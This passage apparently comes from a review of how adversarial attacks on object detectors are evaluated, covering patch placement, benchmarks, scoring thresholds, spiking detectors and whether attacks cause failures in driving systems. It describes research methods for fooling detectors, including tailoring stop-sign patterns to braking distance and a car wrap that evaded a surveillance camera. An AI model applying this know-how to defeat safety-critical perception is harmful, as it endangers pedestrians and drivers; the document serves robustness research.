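So Lu and colleagues were right about the attacks they tested, but later attacks did not behave as they expected. Their point about many frames still applies, because YOLO v2 recognised the poster in more than a quarter of the outdoor frames, and whether a car would have stopped depends on the rest of the driving system.

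The laboratory results alone would also have been misleading. Indoors, the poster seems equally effective against both detectors, but outdoors its success rate against Faster R-CNN falls by more than half.

### Does position matter?

Two studies of patches on detectors appear to disagree about whether a patch's location matters. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) placed a 20 by 20 pixel patch in the top left corner of every image, which reduced a Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10 to 25.14. With the patch at random positions, mAP fell to 25.51. They concluded that location makes no difference, because the detector searches the whole image for candidate regions and the patch attracts them wherever it is.

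Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained a 100 by 100 pixel patch, which covers 5.78 per cent of the image, to make a YOLOv3 detector miss everything in view. A patch trained and tested at the centre of the image had a success rate of 95 per cent. Moving it by as little as one pixel cut the rate to about 18 per cent. Training the patch at random positions gave a rate of 72.1 per cent.

The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues tested each patch under the conditions it was trained for. They trained the random-position patch at random positions and never moved the fixed one. Their experiment shows that a patch can be trained to work anywhere, while Pavlitskaya and colleagues show what happens when a patch is moved without that training.

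Pavlitskaya and colleagues measure success by comparing each attacked image with the same image carrying a plain white patch. If the detector finds eight objects with the white patch and two with the adversarial one, that image scores 75 per cent. The overall score is the average over all images. When they repeated the training with different random seeds, the score varied by up to 3.75 percentage points. Giving each image in a training batch its own patch position raised the average score from 72.1 to 73.5 per cent, a smaller difference than the variation between seeds.

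The worst case depends on the attacker. Someone who can edit the digital image can place the patch to the exact pixel, so 95 per cent applies. Someone with a printed patch can't place it that precisely, so 72 per cent is the better estimate. The 18 per cent figure describes only a badly trained attack, but a tester who took a patch trained at a fixed position and tried it elsewhere would get the same figure and might mistake the weak attack for a robust detector.

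Even the 72 per cent figure overstates how well these patches work when printed. When the researchers held printed patches up to a camera, no object's confidence fell below the threshold of 0.5, so the detector still reported every object. They then retrained the patches with the rotations, size changes and colour changes described above. The average success rate was 56.1 per cent with random placement and 35.8 per cent when the patch moved within a gradually growing window. The researchers report these figures under their real-world experiments but describe them as averages over training runs on COCO images, so the figures may not come from photographs of printed patches.

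The most thorough search over positions concerns classifiers. For a benchmark called PatchMap, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, took ten existing patches in three sizes and pasted them at every second pixel, across and down, of 224 by 224 pixel photographs. For a 50 by 50 pixel patch showing a plate, a standard ResNet-50 classifier gave these results:

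| How the position is chosen | Images misclassified, per cent |
|---|---|
| Most harmful position for each image | 84 |
| On the object, found by a separate segmentation model | 46 |
| Random | 39 |
| Best of four fixed positions near the centre | 32 |

Even a 10 by 10 pixel patch, which covers 0.2 per cent of the image, caused an error in at least one position in 69 per cent of images.

The top row assumes that the attacker sees each image first and then places the patch. That makes sense for a digital attack, where a tester may pick the worst option image by image. A sticker on a van, by contrast, stays where it is while the camera takes thousands of pictures. Its owner can choose only the position that does the most harm on average, and three quantities that are easy to confuse always come in this order:

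average of each image's worst position ≥ best single position for all images ≥ average over random positions

For the plate patch, the left-hand side is 84 per cent and the right-hand side is 39 per cent. The relevant figure for the van lies somewhere between them. Taking the best of four positions near the centre doesn't determine it, because those positions did worse than random placement. Ordinary occlusion may also account for part of the 84 per cent, since a patch that covers the one part that identifies an object can cause an error whatever is printed on it.

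### How patch benchmarks choose their conditions

Three recent benchmarks test patches or similar patterns on many detectors at once, under quite different conditions.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* trains its benchmark patches on the 11 detectors it tests. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead take finished patterns from earlier papers and put them on vehicles and people in a driving simulator. The simulator lets them repeat exactly the same scene with and without the pattern, which is almost impossible outdoors. Each attack appears in 7,200 images that combine three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three locations.

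| | Defence benchmark | PADetBench | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 94, from 13 attacks | ready-made, from 20 attacks in the main tests | one trained for each model |
| Models | 11 detectors, 11 defences | 48 detectors | 6 detectors, 5 vision-language models |
| Views | digital images, plus 540 photographs | simulated | digital images |
| Compared with | the undefended detector | clean scenes and random noise | a plain grey patch |
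| Summary | mean and lowest AP | each attack separately | success rate and type of failure |

In the defence benchmark, ranking by worst case (the lowest score) instead of the mean changes which of the nine uncertified defences is best for 5 of the 11 detectors. On RetinaNet, NutNet has the higher mean (82.75 AP against 81.26 for PAD), but PAD has a much higher worst case (79.37 against 71.18). Not all five changes are meaningful, since the two leading means on SSD differ by only 0.03 points.

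The ranking of defences changes again when the patches are printed and photographed. The researchers photographed 30 printed patches from 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles from −90 to 90 degrees and under five levels of light. PAD, one of the best defences on digital images, fell behind many of the others because it mistook people for patches and removed them. Attacks were weaker from further away and in brighter light, and defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of facing the patch directly. The 540 frames include only 18 per patch, so these trends are more reliable than the result for any single combination of distance, angle and light.

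Lian and colleagues likewise report that weather, distance and camera angle easily affect whether an attack succeeds. When they removed rain, snow, fog, night scenes and distant views, several attacks on a YOLOv7 detector became more effective. Bad weather makes detection harder, but it also hides the patch's pattern. A patch may therefore do the most harm in a clear, close view, and a tester who adds harsh conditions to be cautious can end up with a lower attack success rate.

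The ranking of detectors changes depending on whether they are compared by average or lowest score. Across the eight vehicle attacks, the detector DDOD has a higher average mAP than the detector PAA (65.4 versus 58.9) but a lower minimum (43.3 versus 47.4). A large sensitivity to conditions doesn't by itself show that the ranking would change under different conditions.

The simulator's random-noise control is perhaps its most useful part. ACTIVE is a camouflage pattern for vehicles and one of the strongest attacks in the benchmark. The scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

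| Detector | Clean | Random noise | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2 | 37.5 | 14.1 |
| ATSS | 83.0 | 47.7 | 23.1 |
| YOLOv5 | 88.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| YOLOv7 | 90.6 | 77.4 | 76.2 |

Lian and colleagues define attack success as the share of the clean score that is lost. By this measure, ACTIVE scores 16 per cent against YOLOv7, and random noise alone scores 15 per cent. Against Faster R-CNN, the optimised pattern clearly adds to the loss, but noise accounts for more than half of the total.

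None of these are worst-case scores for the detectors, since the patterns come from attacks on other, mostly older models, and an attacker with access to a current model would train a new pattern. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that attacks lag behind new detectors. Liang and colleagues found the same lag incidentally. One of their image collections shows people in shirts with adversarial patterns made for earlier detectors, and all 11 of their models still found at least 95 per cent of the wearers.

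### A grey patch as a control

Liang and colleagues trained a new patch for every model. They compared six detectors with five compact vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and reply in text, here with the coordinates of a box. Every test image shows one person. The patch is centred on the person, and each side is half as long as the shorter side of the person's box, so the head and limbs stay visible.

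A patch of that size can cause a failure just by covering the body. The conditional attack success rate (cASR) separates this effect from that of the pattern. It includes only images in which the model still finds the person, with an IoU of at least 0.5, when a plain grey patch is in the same place. The cASR is the share of these images in which the adversarial patch causes a failure.

Suppose a model detects the person in all of 100 images without a patch and in 80 with the grey patch. With the adversarial patch, it detects the person in only 20 images, all of them among those 80. The plain success rate is 80 per cent, but this includes 20 failures that any patch would have caused. Subtracting those failures gives 60 per cent, which is too low because the total still includes the 20 images where the grey patch was enough to prevent detection. The conditional rate excludes those images, giving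 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent.

The control matters most for models that draw tight boxes around the visible part of a person. Covering the person's middle may shrink a tight box until its overlap falls below the threshold, while a looser box still passes. Without the control, a benchmark would give the more precise model a lower score.

The researchers also sort the failures. In an omission, the model returns no box. In a substitution, its box lands on the patch, and in a displacement it lands on neither the patch nor the person. They tested on 331 images similar to the training images and on 999 street scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company. All figures are percentages of the images that passed the grey test:

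| Model | cASR, similar images | of which omissions | cASR, street scenes | of which omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3 | 72.8 | 86.1 | 81.5 |
| YOLO26s | 65.3 | 62.2 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 | 53.5 | 80.4 | 61.2 |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 15.6 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| GDINO-Tiny | 63.6 | 49.4 | 62.1 | 8.8 |
| GDINO-Base | 54.9 | 29.9 | 40.2 | 1.4 |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 56.7 | 35.4 | 4.6 |
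| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 | 53.4 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 0.0 | 39.7 | 0.0 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 9.6 | 0.0 |

The last five rows are the vision-language models. As a group they are about as vulnerable as the detectors, and vulnerability varies more within each group than between the two. The ranking of models also depends on the images. YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2 are about equally vulnerable on the first set, but on street scenes the patch succeeds twice as often against RT-DETRv2 as against YOLO26s.

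How a model fails depends largely on its output format. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B begin each box with a special token, and the attack can suppress the box by making that token unlikely. The last three models write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always return some box, so the attack can only move it.

Liang and colleagues attribute the low rates of these three models partly to this format. That is plausible, but if so, the attack is poorly suited to these models, and a loss aimed at the coordinates might do much better. In the prompt tests, rewording the request while keeping the same patch raised MiniCPM-V's failure rate from 9.2 to 42.7 per cent, so 9.2 per cent was well below its worst case.

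They also argue that omissions are the least dangerous failures, because a system can detect that it received no box but can't detect that a confident box is in the wrong place. This holds for a robot trying to locate a particular person. But a car's pedestrian detector also returns no box when the street is empty, so the car has no reason to treat a missing box as a failure.

The conditional rate also has a drawback, because it evaluates each model on a different set of images. InternVL3-2B passed the grey test on only 305 of the 999 street scenes. Its conditional rate of 35.4 per cent looks better than GDINO-Base's 40.2 per cent, but with no patch InternVL3-2B finds 27.6 per cent of the pedestrians, while GDINO-Base finds 90.7 per cent. The conditional rate isolates the pattern's added effect, so an operator who wants to know how often the system misses people also needs the unconditional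 rate.

### The same patch at different thresholds

Scoring settings change these results as much as the choice of model does, and can reverse which model looks safer. When Liang and colleagues raised the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, Qwen3-VL-2B went from 20.1 to 95.6 per cent, because its slightly misplaced boxes now counted as failures. PaliGemma 2-3B, which mostly returns no box at all, rose only from 55.2 to 68.6 per cent.

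Changing the confidence threshold has an equally large effect on some detectors. The first three models in this table are closed-set detectors, which know a fixed list of classes. The other three are open-vocabulary detectors, which compare parts of the image with a written label such as "person". They usually run at lower thresholds, so the researchers tested them over a lower range. The figures are conditional success rates in per cent, and a dash marks a threshold that they did not test:

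| Confidence threshold | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 | YOLO-World | GDINO-Tiny | GDINO-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.2 | 40.7 | 34.7 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | – | – | – | 16.8 | 29.3 | 22.5 |
| 0.25 | 73.1 | 56.7 | 49.8 | – | – | – |
| 0.3 | – | – | – | 18.2 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| 0.4 | – | – | – | 23.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 78.3 | 65.3 | 61.9 | – | – | – |
| 0.7 | 83.8 | 67.9 | 68.6 | – | – | – |

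Each model is tested with the same patch at every threshold. For GDINO-Tiny, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the attack's success rate from 4.5 to 81.2 per cent. In most images, this detector evidently still finds the person, but the patch lowers the confidence of the correct box to between 0.1 and 0.4, so the threshold determines whether it counts as a detection. For YOLO11s, the success rate is 67.2 per cent at 0.1 and 83.8 per cent at 0.7, so in most cases the patch removes the correct box almost entirely.

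The threshold also changes how the detectors rank. At a threshold of 0.1, YOLO-World is the most vulnerable of the three open-vocabulary detectors, and at 0.2 it is the least. In the main results, which use 0.5 for closed-set and 0.3 for open-vocabulary detectors, GDINO-Tiny and RT-DETRv2 seem about equally vulnerable (63.6 and 61.9 per cent). At 0.1, the only threshold the researchers tested on both, the rates are 4.5 and 34.7 per cent.

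An operator can't simply choose a threshold of 0.1, because a lower threshold helps against vanishing attacks but lets more false boxes through. The attacker doesn't set the threshold, so the useful worst case is the rate at the threshold the system will use, not the highest rate in each column. Even that rate may be too high for a printed patch, because Liang and colleagues applied all their patches digitally.

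## Does the strongest attack always produce the worst failure?

An attack optimizes a loss, an evaluator reports a metric such as mAP, and the people who rely on the detector care about consequences such as a collision. All three usually worsen together, but the attack with the greatest effect on one can have less effect on another, so calling an attack "the strongest" is not very informative unless the tester specifies the loss, metric or consequence.

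### When two measures disagree

In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, CAA with ε = 30 and OSFD each reduced a Faster R-CNN's mAP by 95.7 per cent, but they caused different failures. The localisation score, which ignores labels, fell by 59.7 per cent under CAA and 97.5 per cent under OSFD. The classification score fell by 80.7 per cent under CAA and 72.9 per cent under OSFD. OSFD is therefore worse when the user needs to know where objects are, while CAA is worse when the user needs to know what they are.

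mAP can also miss a harm entirely. PhantomSponges floods the detector's clean-up step with false boxes, partly to slow it down. It cost six of the seven detectors between 11 and 19 per cent of their mAP, but mAP takes no account of time, so these figures don't show whether the slowdown worked.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that mAP exaggerates the danger to pedestrians. If a patch breaks one good box into several loose ones, none of them may reach an IoU of 0.5, and mAP drops as if the detector had missed the person. They argue that a car would still brake for the loose boxes. They instead count an attack on an image as successful only if at least one person in it has no box touching them.

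They compared their patch, P3A, with an earlier one called T-SEA, for 64 combinations of training and test detector. In 58 of these, P3A did better on both measures. In the other six the measures disagreed, as in these two:

| Trained on | Tested on | Patch | mAP | Images with a hidden person, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv3-tiny | T-SEA | 10.83 | 80.09 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv3-tiny | P3A | 3.21 | 75.34 |
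| YOLOv4-tiny | YOLOv3 | T-SEA | 35.14 | 47.89 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | YOLOv3 | P3A | 40.64 | 56.73 |

In both pairs, the patch that causes the larger drop in mAP hides people in fewer images. Under the new measure, an attack succeeds if it hides just one person, so a crowded image gives the attacker many chances. But the attack fails if a neighbour's box overlaps the hidden person by even a single pixel.

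Research on backdoors has the same problem. In these attacks, an attacker tampers with the training data so that a trigger pattern later causes errors. *BadDet+* (2026) calls mAP a poor proxy for whether objects disappear. It also criticises mislabelling success rates that count an object as mislabelled as soon as the wrong label appears, because the detector may still draw a second box with the right label.

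### The detector that kept its boxes

In *Fluently Lying*, Daye Kang and Hyeongboo Baek describe a case where a stronger search made the failure easier to notice. They attacked four spiking detectors, whose neurons add up inputs over time, send a pulse when the total passes a threshold, and then reset. Special chips can run such networks on little energy, because addition takes less energy than multiplication. Of the four, only EMS-YOLO meets all the requirements Kang and Baek set for these chips: all-or-nothing pulses, no multiplication and no large matrix operations.

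The attack minimises the sum of the confidences of all candidate boxes. On an ordinary detector, this makes the boxes disappear. With a perturbation budget of 8, 10-step PGD removed 99.6 per cent of YOLOv3-tiny's detections and 95.9 per cent of its mAP. On EMS-YOLO, the same attack cut mAP by 92.0 per cent, from 0.528 to 0.042, but reduced the number of detections by only 29.0 per cent. In one example image, the detector drew five correct boxes before the attack and five boxes on empty background after it.

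Kang and Baek measure this gap with a Quality Corruption Index:

index = percentage of mAP lost − percentage of detections lost

For YOLOv3-tiny the index is 95.9 − 99.6 = −3.7, so accuracy and the number of boxes fell together. For EMS-YOLO it is 92.0 − 29.0 = 63.0, which means most boxes remained but nearly all were wrong. A safety monitor that raises an alarm when detections suddenly disappear would catch the first failure but could easily miss the second.

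They then varied the budget, the search and the loss on EMS-YOLO:

| Attack | Budget | mAP lost, per cent | Detections lost, per cent | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 2 | 59.1 | 75.4 | −16.3 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 4 | 81.0 | 72.2 | +8.8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 8 | 92.0 | 29.0 | +63.0 |
| Margin loss instead of confidence sum | 8 | 88.0 | 69.1 | +18.9 |
| APGD, 100 steps | 8 | 89.4 | 89.0 | +0.4 |

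With 100 steps of ordinary PGD, the index was +5.6. APGD, the strongest search here, produced a failure that any box counter would detect. The search that used the least compute caused the failure that is hardest to notice. Testers often run only their strongest attack and treat its result as a limit on the damage, but Kang and Baek conclude that on EMS-YOLO this "bounds the wrong direction".

The result also varies a lot between images. Among 980 images in which EMS-YOLO had detected something before the attack, accuracy fell more than the number of boxes did in 88 per cent, and the number of boxes fell more in the rest. For single images, Kang and Baek calculate the index with precision instead of mAP, and it ranges from −254 to about 1,300. A value near 1,300 is only possible if the attack multiplied the number of boxes by at least twelve.

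### Why did the better search remove more boxes?

The attack's loss falls whenever a box loses confidence, whether or not the box was correct, and has no term for a box's position or label. A thorough search keeps lowering confidence until most boxes are below 0.25, the threshold Kang and Baek use to count detections. A less thorough search can stop while many boxes are still above 0.25 but no longer on the objects.

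By then, little accuracy remains. Removing the false boxes lowers the loss further but can slightly raise mAP. For example, if a correct box ranks below three false ones, removing those three raises the precision at that box from 1/4 to 1.

The first three rows of the table suggest that the 10-step search did poorly at its own task. Every image allowed with a budget of 2 is also allowed with a budget of 8. Since an attack removed 75.4 per cent of the detections at the smaller budget, at least that much is possible at the larger one, where PGD removed only 29.0 per cent. Kang and Baek reject this reading, saying that the 10-step results are not under-optimised because the effect persists with 20, 50 and 100 steps. But a fall in the index from 63.0 to 5.6 looks much more like an unfinished search than a stable result. The damage to EMS-YOLO was still real, and an attacker could cause it with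 the same ten steps.

### How far does the result reach?

The evidence that APGD reduced accuracy less than 10-step PGD is weak. mAP was 0.056 under APGD and 0.042 under 10-step PGD, a difference of 0.014, but EMS-YOLO's clean mAP varies by up to 0.03 between runs because of how GPUs order their calculations. The difference in detections lost, 89.0 against 29.0 per cent, is far too large to be explained by this variation.

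The effect appeared in only one of the four spiking detectors and on one dataset, COCO. The ordinary detectors YOLOv3-tiny, YOLOv8s and YOLOX-S lost boxes and accuracy together, as expected, and so did compressed versions of YOLOv3-tiny. Kang and Baek did not run the full AutoAttack suite and did not determine the cause.

Spiking networks are also unusually hard to attack properly. A neuron either sends a pulse or doesn't, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attackers instead use the gradient of a smooth function, called a surrogate gradient. In tests on spiking image classifiers, *Attacking the Spike* (2022) found that the choice of surrogate strongly affects how often APGD succeeds. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that reusing the surrogate from training can make attacks weak, and tries several surrogates until one works.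 In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjusted the surrogate's shape during the attack. They broke many more defences and concluded that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks.

Kang and Baek argue on three grounds that gradient masking does not explain their result. First, attacks computed on other models had little effect on EMS-YOLO, whereas such attacks usually look strong by comparison when gradients are masked. Second, more PGD steps steadily removed more boxes. Third, they added a term to the attack that disturbs the running totals inside the neurons. This raised the loss of mAP from 92.0 to 94.4 per cent on EMS-YOLO and changed almost nothing on the other three detectors. The third argument is the weakest, because the increase is about 0.013 mAP, again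 less than the variation between runs. Even if the gradients are informative, a better surrogate might lower mAP further or change the mix of failures.

The study's criticism applies to testers who run a single powerful algorithm. A tester who runs several attacks and keeps the lowest mAP would report 0.042, not 0.056. But the tester couldn't tell from that number alone that most of the boxes were still there.

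Silent failures can also occur in non-spiking detectors. If one of the mislabelling attacks in *TOG* (2020) kept every box and made every label wrong, it would score 100 on Kang and Baek's index. EMS-YOLO is unusual because an attack meant to remove boxes had this effect by accident.

### One threshold, two opposite effects

The confidence threshold can make a detector look safe against one failure and unsafe against another. Suppose a detector finds the three pedestrians in an image with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A vanishing attack lowers these to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.15. A separate fabrication attack leaves the original confidences unchanged and adds four false pedestrians with confidences of 0.55, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20.

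| Confidence threshold | Pedestrians missed under the vanishing attack | False pedestrians under the fabrication attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0 |

For fixed attacked images, the two columns always move in opposite directions because raising the threshold can only remove boxes, so missed objects can only increase and false boxes can only decrease. Liang and colleagues saw only the increase in missed objects, with success rates rising alongside the threshold, because all their patches were designed to hide people from the detector.

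No threshold in the table is the worst for both attacks. A tester who chooses 0.6 to be cautious about missed pedestrians would report that the fabrication attack has no effect.

### Which failures matter to a car?

A detector passes its boxes to other software, which may ignore some errors and amplify others. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with printed stop signs. They filmed altered signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4, measured how often each detector detected them, and fed these rates into a driving simulator with tracking, planning and braking software. The most successful pattern hid the sign from YOLOv2 71.2 per cent of the time, averaged over nine distance ranges. Yet none of the attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

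One reason is that the tracker keeps a sign in memory until the detector has missed it in several consecutive frames. With a limit of six frames, an attack that independently hides the sign in 60 per cent of frames has less than a 5 per cent chance of hiding it throughout a given run of six. If the attack hides the sign in 98 per cent of frames, that chance is about 89 per cent.

Much of the attacks' measured success also came from the five of nine distance ranges beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 could not detect even an unaltered sign. Averaged the same way, an unaltered sign would count as hidden 66.4 per cent of the time, so the pattern raised that rate by only about 5 percentage points.

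Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to make the car run the sign. A car that first detects a sign within its braking distance cannot stop in time, so they trained the patterns only for distances between the braking distance and the furthest point at which the detector normally sees a sign. They also matched the sign sizes used in training to those a camera records as the car approaches, when the sign is small and distant in most frames. For one pattern against YOLOv5, the average success rate rose from 41.0 to 62.3 per cent. At 35 miles per hour, the share of trials in which the car ran the sign rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

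Each of these driving results comes from only ten runs. The simulator also dropped detections at random, but real misses probably cluster, which would make long gaps more common and the original attacks more dangerous than they seemed. Some older attacks can also cause a complete system to fail. A T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians caused collisions in about 47 per cent of simulated runs before the redesign and 82 per cent after it.

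In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that commercial systems commonly store a sign once they have detected it and discard it only after the car has passed. They tested sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models, and only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked (6.67 per cent). The average success rate in the papers that introduced the attacks was 51.6 per cent.

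To hide a sign from such a system, an attack must succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. A fake sign has to succeed only once. Suppose there are ten such moments and an attack works at each one independently:

| Success at each moment, per cent | Real sign stays hidden, per cent | Fake sign registers, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| 90 | 35 | almost 100 |

A fabrication attack that works half the time would therefore damage this system more than a vanishing attack that works 90% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues calculate that ignoring the memory can misstate an attack's success rate by about 50 percentage points.

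The harm from misplaced boxes also depends on the system. Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes worse than missing ones, which can be true for robots even if Cao and colleagues are right about cars.

### A worst case for each harm

Worst-case evaluators can answer these objections by first defining the harm and then searching for its worst case. If the harm is a car running a stop sign, the tester should look for the pattern that causes the most violations, as Wang, Luo and colleagues did. If the harm is a failure that counting boxes would miss, the tester could look for the lowest mAP among attacks that remove at most 30 per cent of detections. On EMS-YOLO, 10-step PGD would meet that limit but APGD would not.

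Choosing a loss that suits the harm helps, and Chow and colleagues provide separate losses for vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling. But a suitable loss doesn't guarantee the worst result. Cao and colleagues designed a loss to hide people by reducing confidence and overlap together, yet on YOLOv3-tiny the older patch, trained to reduce only confidence, hid someone in more images. The tester should therefore score the images from every attack against every harm on the list, which requires no further attacks.

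The approach depends on knowing how people will use the detector. A company that sells the same detector to carmakers and robot builders would need a worst case for each use, and a competing detector might do better on one and worse on the other.

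## Why do some researchers prefer typical-case measures?

A typical-case measure describes how a detector performs over a stated distribution of attacks or conditions. It can be an average, a quantile or a probability of failure. Researchers who prefer such measures doubt that real attackers resemble the one in a standard robustness test. They also want to know how often a system will fail, which a worst-case score does not measure. Most of their experiments use image classifiers, so parts of their argument apply to detectors only by analogy.

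### Do real attackers make tiny changes?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examines what attackers are allowed to do in well over fifty papers on defences. In nearly all of them, the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers tolerate the result. A spammer can design the whole image from scratch.

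These researchers' best-known example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to drive through a junction can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works at any distance and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid traffic-camera fines would gain little from a subtle pattern on the plate, because a person may review the photograph if the software misreads it. Fake mud or a spray that overexposes the plate in the photograph would work better.

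Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reach a similar view from security practice. They argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics, which is why security teams have not made defences against adversarial attacks a priority. In one case study, of a commercial phishing-page detector, they found that most failures came from natural changes the developers had not predicted, and they found no evidence of attacks that used gradients. But their case studies concern phishing and spam, where simple tricks have worked for decades, and they concede that real attackers may be computing gradients, though no one can prove it yet.

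A recent demonstration with a surveillance camera supports both sides. In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen wrapped a Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at the hacking conference Def Con. Flock's cameras read number plates and identify vehicles by make, colour and other visible details. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell*, the camera recorded the Yaris but did not classify it as a car. Swearingen reported running about 31 million tests beforehand, so at least one person outside the usual research papers has searched at length for a way to fool a deployed camera. The wrap is also garish, which fits Gilmer and colleagues' point that people who attack deployed systems don't care about invisibility. This was a single public test, and it doesn't show how often drivers try anything similar.

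Gilmer and colleagues argue that realistic attackers often have more freedom than the standard threat model allows. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1. Its accuracy fell to zero when they could change only the background pixels, but by any amount. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six attempts and without access to the model's weights. Their argument doesn't by itself favour averages, because a tester who accepts it could switch to a more plausible set of changes and still report the lowest score, which might be lower than before.

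The argument counts more directly against some defences. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. A defence that lowers the clean score helps this attacker. In the re-evaluation by Li and colleagues, MTD's adversarial training lowered that score by about 21 points.

### Measuring the chance of failure

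Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, consider worst-case definitions too strong for practical networks. Real inputs, they observe, mostly come from distributions that no attacker controls. They propose probabilistic robustness, which requires a network to be robust with at least a stated probability. For a classifier f and an image x with the true label y, the usual definition is

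PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn from a stated distribution

A detector needs a more precise definition of a correct output. For one pedestrian, it could be a box with the right label, an IoU of at least 0.5 and a confidence above the system's threshold. PR would then be the probability that the detector still outputs such a box after a random perturbation. The 2026 method by Liu, Chi and colleagues for certifying YOLO detectors estimates something close to this.

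Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give two reasons for estimating the probability that a network fails. First, a test that checks only whether a damaging input exists gives the same result for a network that fails once in a billion cases as for one that fails half the time. Second, most applications tolerate some risk, so a manufacturer needs to know whether the failure rate is acceptably low. They give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Such a network will almost certainly fail in some cases, and somebody still has to decide whether it is safe to use.

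Estimating a small failure probability by plain sampling takes many runs. If a network fails once in a million random perturbations, a tester needs about 100 million runs to see 100 failures. Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which reaches rare failures in stages. The method needs a measure of how close each input is to failing. For a classifier, this is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, and the classifier fails when this difference reaches zero.

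Suppose the method starts with 1,000 random perturbations and keeps the 100 that come closest to causing a failure. It copies these until there are 1,000 again and moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that leaves the copy further from failure than the worst of those 100. It then keeps the 100 closest to failure and repeats the process. Each round lowers the estimated failure probability by a factor of ten, so a one-in-a-million failure takes about six rounds. If the estimate drops below a preset minimum before any failure appears, the method stops and reports a probability of zero. This is a statistical conclusion and doesn't prove that no failure exists.

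Webb and colleagues' examples are a network that steers an aircraft away from collisions and one that classifies handwritten digits. A tester could apply the method to a detector by measuring how far the confidence of the best box on a pedestrian is above the threshold.

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the system runs. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 108,000 frames an hour. If each frame has a one-in-a-million chance of a missed pedestrian, a thousand cars driving for an hour will produce about 108 misses. Most may be harmless because the detector finds the pedestrian again in the next frame, but the per-image rate doesn't show whether misses come singly or in long runs.

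### Between the mean and the minimum

Suppose a tester scores two detectors on a measure that can be averaged over conditions, such as recall. Detector A scores 50 in 99 per cent of conditions and 5 in the other 1 per cent. Detector B scores 40 in the first group and 30 in the second. A has the higher mean, 49.55 against 39.9, but B has the higher minimum, 30 against 5.

Several measures lie between the average case and the worst case. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) ignore the most harmful fraction ρ of perturbations and take the worst result among the rest. They argue that a few rare events cause most of the performance loss in worst-case training, and that adversarial examples seem to occupy a tiny part of the space of allowed images. Another option is to average the results over the worst fraction of cases, a measure known in finance as conditional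 value at risk.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 49.55 | 39.9 |
| Lowest score, ignoring the worst 1% | 50 | 40 |
| Lowest score, ignoring the worst 0.5% | 5 | 30 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 41 | 38 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 5 | 30 |
| Minimum | 5 | 30 |

The ranking of the two detectors changes as soon as the ignored share drops below 1 per cent. With the mean of the worst cases, the ranking changes when the mean covers the worst 3.5 per cent. Ignoring a fixed share is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for how bad the ignored cases are. A's result in the second row would be 50 whether it scored 0 or 45 in its worst 1 per cent of conditions.

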